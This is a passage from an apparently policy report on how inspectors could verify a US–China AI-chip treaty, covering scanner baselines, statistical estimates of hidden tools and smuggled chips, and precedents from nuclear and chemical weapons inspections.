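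In February 1993 Blix formally asked for access to both sites. IAEA records show that North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused to let inspectors in. Nearly a decade later, the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. According to Hiroshima for Peace, as of September 2022 the IAEA had not had access to any location in the country since April 2009.

North Korea's case shows an exception to the example of the forty-first fab. Inspectors visiting a listed site can discover unlisted activity if something at the site carries traces of it. The plutonium carried such traces in North Korea, and chips in a declared data centre could carry traces of unlisted chipmaking.

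### What a fab leaves behind

A fab produces records and physical evidence that could serve the same purposes. The parallels below are inferences from how fabs work.

| Evidence | Nuclear parallel | What might reveal an omission | Innocent explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water bills | The pilot plant's power records | The fab uses far more than its declared tools need | Other equipment may share the meter |
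| Scanner logs and production records | The pilot plant's operating records | The logs show more exposures than the declared output needs | The fab's own staff can alter them |
| Purchases of blank wafers and photoresist | Uranium entering a plant | The fab buys more than its declared output needs | The fab may be building up stocks |
| Finished AI chips | Samples of plutonium and waste | More chips are in use than the declared fabs could have made | Some chips may be imports, and the state can hide others |
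| Floors, pipes and power connections | Closed parts of the pilot plant | A reinforced base and pipework have no machine attached | The fab may have scrapped the machine |

Finished chips may be the most useful evidence because they end up far from the fab. Suppose a state's declared fabs could have made at most 200,000 chips of a certain model, and inspectors find 230,000 in its data centres. Either at least 30,000 came from somewhere else, or the state understated what its fabs could make. As in North Korea, inspectors would then know that something was missing from the declaration but not where it was.

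South Africa's experience also suggests that each state should promise, when it signs the treaty, to keep all existing logs, accounts and shipping papers for its scanners, however old. If the duty began only when the treaty took effect, a fab could legally delete its records before then.

### Estimating how many tools are on neither list

Inspectors can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many tools are missing from both. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from biologists, who catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of the next catch have marks.

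Suppose a state declares 900 tools. Foreign suppliers, satellite analysts and former employees separately identify 300 tools in the country, and 270 of these are in the declaration. The declaration therefore includes 90% of the tools that outsiders found. If outsiders were equally likely to find any tool, it should also include about 90% of all the tools:

$$N \approx \frac{900\times300}{270}=1{,}000$$

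The two lists contain 930 different tools (900 plus 300, minus the 270 on both). That leaves about 70 on neither list. Inspectors would start with the 30 that outsiders found and the state had not declared, since they would have an address or a serial number for each.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a tool more or less likely to be on the other. A state that hides tools breaks this assumption. Suppose it has another 200 tools in a fab that no outsider knows about. Neither list would include them, so the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true total is 1,200.

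The estimate can also be too high. If outsiders knew mostly about imported tools and the state declared mostly domestic ones, the lists might share only 180 tools, and the formula would give 1,500. If mistyped serial numbers hid 14 of the 270 matches, the estimate would rise to about 1,055, including some 55 tools that don't exist.

Capture–recapture is therefore better at showing that a declaration is too short than at showing that it is complete. It works best when the second list comes from people the state doesn't control and covers many kinds of fab.

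### Estimating production from serial numbers

Serial numbers can help with tools that no foreign firm has recorded. Allied statisticians used them in the Second World War to estimate how many tanks Germany was building. Suppose inspectors see eight scanners from one Chinese toolmaker, and the highest serial number is 48. If the toolmaker numbers its machines consecutively from 1, there are 40 numbers up to 48 that inspectors haven't seen, or an average of five before each one they have. The best guess is that about five more lie above the highest:

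$$N \approx 48+\frac{48}{8}-1=53$$

This guess has a wide margin of error. If the toolmaker had built 68 scanners, inspectors who saw eight at random would still find none numbered above 48 about one time in twenty.

The estimate fails if the toolmaker skips numbers, starts at 100 or uses a separate series for each factory. It also fails if the eight machines aren't a random sample. If a state showed inspectors only its older fabs, they would see low serial numbers and the estimate would be too small. Now that the method is well known, a toolmaker that wanted to hide its output could number its machines at random.

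Inspectors could partly address this problem by using the serial numbers on a scanner's parts. The laser, the lens and the wafer stage each have their own, often from a different firm, so inspectors could make a separate estimate of the number of scanners from each. If they estimated 53 scanners from the frames and 80 from the lenses, they would have reason to visit the lens maker, though the extra lenses might be spares or have failed their tests.

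### How many imported scanners does China have?

China's imported scanners are the easiest part of a baseline to establish, because nearly all the advanced ones come from ASML. Published totals still range from about 180 to 1,400, mostly because they count different things.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from ASML and four other toolmakers. It published China's share of ASML's unit sales, and ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025) gives the worldwide totals. Multiplying the two gives the number of units sold to China.

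| ASML machines | Sold worldwide | China's share | Sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 2023 | 125 | 45% | About 56 |
| Immersion, 2024 | 129 | 70% | About 90 |
| All lithography, 2023 | 449 | 44% | About 198 |
| All lithography, 2024 | 418 | 59% | About 247 |

The AI Futures Project's count of about 180 DUV machines imported into China between 2021 and 2024 fits immersion scanners but is too low to include every kind of DUV machine. China bought about 445 lithography machines from ASML in 2023 and 2024. Even if every i-line machine ASML sold in those years went to China, about 325 of the 445 would be DUV. China bought about 146 immersion scanners in the same two years, which leaves about 34 for 2021 and 2022, when China's share of ASML's sales was much smaller.

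Chinese customs data give another count. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands in past five years* lists 40 machines in 2019, 57 in 2020, 93 in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. The 2023 figure is 22 below the estimate from ASML's sales. ASML may record a sale in one year and the machine may cross the border in another, and customs officers may put some machines in other categories. A verifier should therefore expect sources to differ by about a tenth even when nobody is cheating.

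*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that China has "several hundred" machines, but it uses the phrase both for DUV machines in general and for immersion scanners.

The largest figure comes from Shen Bo, president of ASML's China business, who said in TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) that the company would have installed nearly 1,400 machines there by the end of 2023. This total counts installations since 1988, including measurement tools, dry scanners and probably some machines that fabs have since scrapped. Shen also said that ASML aimed to be able to build 500 to 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world. Some outlets mistranslated this as 600 machines installed in China, an error that Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* later corrected.

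Together, these sources suggest that China probably had more than 200 imported immersion scanners at the end of 2024, with about 180 from the previous four years and an unknown number of older ones. This count would include scanners in foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's and SK hynix's, which a territorial treaty would also have to cover. Sales since then would raise the count. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows that its worldwide DUV sales fell from 374 machines in 2024 to 279 in 2025, but those figures aren't broken down by country.

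A baseline for other imported tools would be much harder to build from public data. Hsiao's customs figures for 2023 include 1,476 dry etching machines and 1,780 machines for chemical vapour deposition, but they don't identify the makers. The country of shipment doesn't reliably show whose machines they are either. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States were about $2 billion in 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, while TrendForce reports that the three leading American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 fiscal years. Their factories in Singapore and Malaysia explain part of the gap. But even if American companies made every machine shipped from those two countries, the total would be about $11 billion. Servicing and parts may account for some of the rest.

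### When are two buildings one fab?

A state could also leave tools out of a declaration without lying, if the treaty defined a fab badly. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC buildings connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. SMIC can therefore run the buildings as a single fab, but American export rules treated them as separate. One building made advanced chips and was on the Entity List. The other officially made older chips and could import many tools that the first could not.

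Suppose the first building has ten scanners and the second has eight. If a treaty required states to declare only fabs that make AI chips, and counted each building as a separate fab, the state could declare only the ten scanners in the first building. Its declaration would be complete under the treaty, even though wafers for AI chips could pass through all eighteen.

Patel and colleagues infer that SMIC shares work across the bridge, though they don't document specific wafers crossing it. A treaty should not need such proof. It could define a facility as all the buildings that wafers can move between without passing an inspector, whoever owns them and whatever they officially make. Inspectors should count the tools in all those buildings at the same time, so nobody can avoid the count by moving a machine from one building to another. The IAEA did something similar in South Africa in August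 1992, when it checked the stocks of several facilities almost simultaneously.

This definition still has gaps. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin, a company not on the Entity List, was building a fab across the street from one belonging to PXW, an advanced chipmaker that is on the list. A lorry could carry wafers between the two fabs without a bridge. They also report that suppliers can deliver tools to a warehouse, and the owner can later move them to any fab. The simplest solution is to make states declare every scanner in the country, including those in crates, and to use the definition of a facility only for planning visits.

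### Nobody knows how many chips are already there

A first declaration would also have to cover existing AI chips, whose number is far less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated this range using two methods. First, it added up alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated the volume of China's grey market from the number of sellers and the size of their deals, which gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty in the first method is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10%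 to 80%.

The two kinds of evidence resemble the two lists in capture–recapture, but Epoch AI couldn't use that method. Press reports on sellers rarely give serial numbers, so nobody can tell how many chips appear in both. It is reassuring that the two results agree with each other and roughly match earlier estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk. But the three groups' estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

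A vendor's records can help show that chips are unaccounted for, but they may not show where the chips went. In one of Epoch AI's cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison left about 50,000 processors unexplained, but it could not show whether they had gone to China.

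The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 80 times the 16,000 needed to break the loosest training limit discussed earlier. The Chinese government may not know the true number either, because the buyers include many private companies. It could submit an honest declaration that left out hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Collecting vendor records before there is a treaty

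Vendor records are most useful if someone collects them while vendors still visit the machines. The House committee has shown that a government can obtain such data, getting enough from the toolmakers to identify each toolmaker's top 30 customers in China. A treaty baseline would need more detail: each scanner's model, serial number, delivery address and last known location, and the date an engineer last saw it.

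The allied governments could ask their toolmakers for these records now and store a dated copy. Years later, inspectors could compare it with China's first declaration and ask about any scanner missing from the declaration. The records would also solve a problem that inspectors faced in South Africa, because the supplier's side could provide the shipping papers if the buyer's side withheld them.

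China would know that ASML has records of the scanners it sold, so China would be unlikely to leave one of them out of its declaration without preparing an explanation. It would have more reason to leave out a scanner that came from Aishengna or had passed through several owners.

### Amnesties, challenges and tolerance for error

An amnesty would encourage states and companies to correct their own omissions. For example, a state could add tools and chips to its declaration without penalty for the first 180 days, after which an undeclared scanner would count as a violation. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to stay off the register unless the United States promised not to use it to punish them. South Africa's late admission about its weapons shows the benefit, since inspectors could then interview the people who had built them and visit their workplaces.

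A state might use the amnesty to learn what inspectors already know. It could submit a short list, wait for questions and add only the tools they asked about. Inspectors should therefore keep their other evidence to themselves until the amnesty ends.

Challenge inspections of undeclared sites are the most direct way to look for a fab missing from the declaration. Suppose satellite images and tips point to 50 suspicious buildings, one of which contains a secret fab, and the treaty allows ten challenges a year. Even if inspectors chose buildings at random, they would have a 20% chance of finding the fab in the first year and a 60% chance within three years. They could arrive less quickly than in some other searches, because a state can remove masks and papers overnight but would need much longer to dismantle a scanner and the pipework around it.

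North Korea's refusal of an inspection in 1993 shows that inspectors need more than the right to request a visit. The treaty should state in advance what happens if a state refuses, such as an immediate end to servicing and the supply of parts. Whether China and the United States would accept such visits is a separate question.

States would also have to agree on how much error to tolerate, since even an honest declaration of thousands of machines will contain mistakes. For scanners, they could excuse a wrong room number or a mistyped date but require an explanation for every missing machine. For etching and deposition tools, they could accept small differences in each fab's totals.

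A percentage would be a poor way to set the tolerance for chips. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China has about two million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error would be 20,000, enough to violate even the loosest limit. But inspectors could not enforce a tolerance below 16,000 at first, because the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone is more than a million.

A treaty might have to accept a rough count of old chips but require an exact count of scanners, because scanners will stay useful for much longer.

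## Would China and the United States accept inspectors on their own territory?

Both countries already admit international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites and chemical plants, so they would probably accept visits to declared civilian fabs. Searches for undeclared fabs would be much harder to agree on. Each country has kept ways to refuse or delay inspectors, and neither has faced a challenge inspection.

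### Nuclear inspections by invitation

Nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept safeguards, but President Johnson announced in 1967 that the United States would accept them, except on its weapons programmes. The offer was meant to ease fears of a commercial disadvantage. In *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations calls it critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. The American agreement took effect in 1980, and China's voluntary agreement followed in 1989.

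These offers set an example but did little to test whether a country would accept unwelcome inspections. From 1993 until at least 2004, every IAEA inspection in the United States took place at American request, to monitor material no longer needed for weapons. The committee noted that the IAEA would have little to discover in a state that may lawfully build nuclear weapons. Under an AI treaty, however, inspectors checking chip production in Arizona or Shanghai might discover a violation.

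The US Additional Protocol adds a national security exclusion to the full model text, which lets the government withhold any site or activity of "direct national security significance". According to Arms Control Today, Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, said the exclusion allowed the United States to deny access "anytime, anyplace". Susan Burk of the State Department replied that inspections still served a political purpose by showing American support for the system.

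Congress added more limits in 2006, now in the U.S. Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. American officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. Inspectors can't take environmental samples unless the president first finds that the samples would help the IAEA detect secret nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that setting a good example does not count as helping. The U.S. protocol took effect in 2009, eleven years after the United States signed it. China's took effect in 2002 but covers much less.

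### Hosting chemical inspectors

By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to a November 2025 white paper from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That is more than any other member, and about a tenth of all OPCW industry inspections. In the *Statement By the Head of the Chinese Delegation During the General Debate* (2025), also from the ministry, China reports 33 industry inspections a year for three years running and says that none of its industry inspections has ever found an "issue requiring further attention", such as an undeclared plant.

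These visits show that Chinese companies and officials have long experience of letting foreigners check their stocks and records. But the inspectors went to plants that China had declared, so a clean record doesn't show how China would respond to a search elsewhere.

The United States once wanted inspectors to have much stronger powers. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush proposed in Geneva challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. The U.S. Senate (1997) later attached conditions to ratifying the convention. Samples collected in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories. If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the United States must withhold half of its yearly contribution until the OPCW waives the employee's immunity or the company is satisfied.

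Under a 1998 U.S. law, the government needs a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner doesn't consent. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause that someone has broken the law. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and can reject an individual inspector without court review.

A warrant requirement would make a chip treaty harder to enforce. In the earlier example, one of 50 suspicious buildings contained a secret fab. An American judge is unlikely to issue a warrant for a building with a 2% chance of being the right one. Congress could reduce the problem by making advance consent to inspection a condition of owning a scanner, but someone hiding a scanner would not have given that consent.

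### China's position in the test-ban talks

When states negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, China resisted making on-site inspections easy to start because it feared that rivals would use them to spy on its military sites. The United States wanted an inspection to go ahead unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council voted to stop it, while China wanted a two-thirds majority in favour before one could begin. They settled on 30 votes in favour. China also opposed letting states base an inspection request on their own intelligence, but the final text allows evidence from satellites and other technical means.

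China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but neither has ratified it. In its 2025 white paper, China says it still supports the treaty, lists six certified monitoring stations on its territory, and mentions taking part in on-site inspection activities.

China would probably accept a right of inspection in principle and then bargain over who can trigger one. The rule for voting on inspections could matter more than the inspectors' formal powers, because a veto like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would let either country block a search of its own territory.

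### How inspection can make a state less safe

A state that is complying with a treaty may still have good reason to refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that an agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to gain an advantage than keep the agreement.

Their condition for deterring secret cheating, leaving out the discount for future payoffs, is

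$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G-k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying. $G$ is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and $k$ is the cost of trying.

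Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, $S$ is 80, $G$ is 300 and $k$ is 10. The right side is 50 and the left is $16+64\tau$, so monitors must detect at least 53% of attempts. If the state can safely allow only enough access for 40% detection, no deal is possible. If better-designed inspections raise the safe level to 60%, any detection rate between 53% and 60% will work.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could allow more inspection until the other side was satisfied.

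Their clearest case is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed visits to his palaces and to that office even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

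A country may oppose inspections to hide its weaknesses as well as its strengths. In the 1930s the British navy opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its safety depended on other countries not knowing.

States can also exaggerate the danger. During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. American officials decided they could not accept their own proposal for inspections anywhere at any time. The two sides then agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

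### What a fab could give away

Fabs are awkward to inspect because the same building may supply phone companies, AI developers and the armed forces. Intel makes chips for the US military, and the Pentagon lists SMIC as a Chinese military company. The table applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to four tasks inspectors might do.

| Task | What else inspectors could learn | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
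| Count scanners | The fab's plans to expand | Give totals only to the treaty body |
| Measure how much each scanner prints | How often machines fail | Use a sealed counter that reports monthly totals |
| Compare wafers used with working chips produced | The yield, or share of chips that work | Release only whether the figures match the declaration |
| Check which chips the fab makes | Customers' designs, including military ones | Examine a few finished chips for signs that they are AI chips |

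Counting scanners reveals the least, because inspectors don't need the process recipes, the detailed settings for each step.

Yield is harder to protect, because inspectors need it to check that a fab isn't hiding working chips. Like the British navy, a government might most want to hide a low yield. American officials who knew SMIC's yield could judge how well export controls were working and which tool to restrict next. Chinese officials who knew Intel's could judge how much the United States would depend on Taiwan in a war.

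### Better monitoring and better spying

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, War on the Rocks, August 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. It considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size. To check compliance, monitors might need to know how many chips a data centre has and how heavily it uses them. The same data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work.

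Daley warns that these problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because it lets an analyst combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, hiring data and electricity use. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could learn from data it hands over today.

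How much inspection is adequate is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

The strongest reply is that states can design inspections to answer a narrow question. The missile sensor was used this way in the 1980s, and managed access has protected trade secrets in thousands of chemical inspections. Counting scanners suits this approach better than monitoring training runs, because inspectors can count scanners without knowing what they print.

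For more sensitive questions, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without revealing the inputs. A fab could send it production records, and the other side would learn only whether they matched the declaration. This would keep the fab's yield secret, but false records would still produce a false answer unless inspectors had collected some of the data themselves.

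Daley accepts a role for managed access but wants states to test how much information each method leaks. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley doubts that anyone has yet shown this can work against a determined government. Managed access works best at declared sites, because inspectors can agree in advance on what to cover at a known fab, but a search of an unknown building may expose a secret unrelated to chips.

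### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have objected more to unequal rules than to inspection itself. In China's 2025 arms control white paper, the government gives the United Nations the central role in governing AI and other new technologies. It says that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones or justify sanctions. The paper is China's first on arms control to include a full chapter on emerging fields, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*.

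China's position on verification varies by subject. For biological weapons, it calls for a binding agreement with "an effective verification mechanism". For nuclear weapons, it wants each state to decide for itself how open to be, and considers openness about intentions most useful, according to the text carried by China Daily. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so keeping the number secret helps protect them. Its chip industry is also weaker, so it might prefer to keep its chip numbers secret too.

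That attitude may be changing. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China may become more willing to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risk as it grows more confident that its arsenal is secure (in an article discussed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). If the same applies to chips, China might accept more openness once its own toolmakers are stronger, although the allies would have less to offer by then.

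*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, objects to the American rule that Nvidia's H200 chips pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The scholars write that this raises fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting it could mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. They expect China to reject "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, but see willingness to talk about AI safety. An offer of servicing in return for one-sided inspections would probably meet the same objection, which reciprocal visits would partly answer.

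China also has its own reasons to want some safeguards. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Anthropic's Mythos model made Beijing worry that American AI could attack Chinese networks. Lee thinks this gives China an incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Such a protocol would not require anyone to enter a fab.

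### What Washington has said

American officials talk about AI agreements mainly as a way to manage risks while staying ahead. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Such a protocol would not limit either government. He also wanted to build American values into AI practices and spread them worldwide, and the Chinese white paper objects to something similar.

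The Trump administration has been hostile to global regulators. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. But that same week President Trump proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so he does not oppose all verification.

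Congress could be the larger obstacle. Its recent bills on chipmaking tools would restrict what China can buy without offering to ease those restrictions in return for inspections. Its older laws suggest that it would demand a national security exclusion, American escorts and limits on samples for any inspections in the United States. If China copied those terms, American inspectors would have little chance of finding a hidden Chinese fab.

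Neither government has publicly offered to open its fabs to the other.

### Who would do the inspecting?

The two governments could set up a joint commission and inspect each other, create an international agency, or rely on private firms or neutral states.

| Body | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Each side trusts what its own experts see | Each side may suspect the other's experts of spying |
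| New international agency | Equal rules for every member, which China prefers | Slow to create, and the current US administration would probably oppose it |
| Firms or neutral states | No rival officials in sensitive buildings | Both sides must trust the intermediary's honesty and skill |

In theory, an outside inspector avoids the conflict between openness and security by reporting only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate the inspecting body, as the United States reportedly did with the UN commission in Iraq. A state may also fear that the inspectors would not report the other side's cheating.

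China favours arms control through the United Nations and distrusts exclusive groups, as the Toda Peace Institute describes in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But large agencies don't always satisfy it. In 2025 its delegation also complained that OPCW members had become too quick to hold votes and had abandoned their tradition of consensus.

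Neutral inspectors have a poor record between the United States and China. After the Korean War, Swedish, Swiss, Polish and Czechoslovak teams watched ports in both halves of Korea for forbidden weapons. The American-led command came to see the Polish and Czechoslovak members as partisan and ended inspections in the South in 1956. A private inspection firm would face similar doubts if it depended on American or Chinese customers.

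A bilateral commission with a small joint technical staff seems the most likely first step. Washington would not have to accept a global regulator, and China could count American scanners as well as having its own counted. Daley also suggests a jointly governed secretariat, though for data on training runs.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The IAEA's safeguards department has roughly 900 staff and a regular budget of about €150 million a year. The OPCW has about 500 staff and spends around €80 million a year.

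Suppose a chip treaty covers 100 fabs, packaging plants and toolmakers, and six inspectors visit each one for five days, four times a year. That comes to 12,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate needs 120 inspectors. With two support staff for each, it would have 360 employees and cost about €58 million a year at the OPCW's cost per employee, much less than the price of one EUV scanner. Cameras, resident teams and searches for secret fabs would add to the cost.

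Governments can still underfund an inspectorate for political reasons. The Senate capped the yearly American contribution to the OPCW's regular costs at $25 million, adjusted for inflation, unless Congress approves more.

### Inspecting the allies

Many of the most important sites are in neither China nor the United States. A bilateral deal would need the consent of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, as well as some arrangement with Taiwan.

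The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent. The United States kept its missiles in Western Europe, so five allies, including the Netherlands, signed a separate agreement that let Soviet inspectors visit bases on their territory. But those inspectors were checking American missiles, whereas Chinese inspectors at ASML would be entering a Dutch company's factory. The Dutch government would want a say in who came and what they saw. It already objects to American laws that restrict where ASML can sell.

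Japan and South Korea have long accepted IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear industries. Inspections of their chip industries would raise commercial as well as military concerns. Tokyo Electron would not want experts linked to Naura in its factory, and SK hynix would want to protect its high-bandwidth memory from Chinese rivals. Giving inspectors equal access to Chinese toolmakers might make these visits easier to accept, much as the American offer to accept nuclear inspections reassured Germany and Japan in the 1960s.

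Taiwan is the hardest case, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing claims the island as its territory. In the DigiChina forum, Feifei Hung of the Asia Society points out that Taiwan has no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing. Taiwan already protects its lead in chipmaking by stopping TSMC from taking its most advanced processes overseas. Chinese inspectors at TSMC could learn about the island's power supplies and defences as well as its chips, and Taiwan would almost certainly refuse them.

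The IAEA conducts inspections in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement to which the United States is also a party. A chip treaty could use a similar arrangement, with inspectors from countries that both Taipei and Beijing would tolerate. Beijing would have to accept their count without sending its own inspectors, and Taipei would have to trust that the details would not reach the Chinese military.
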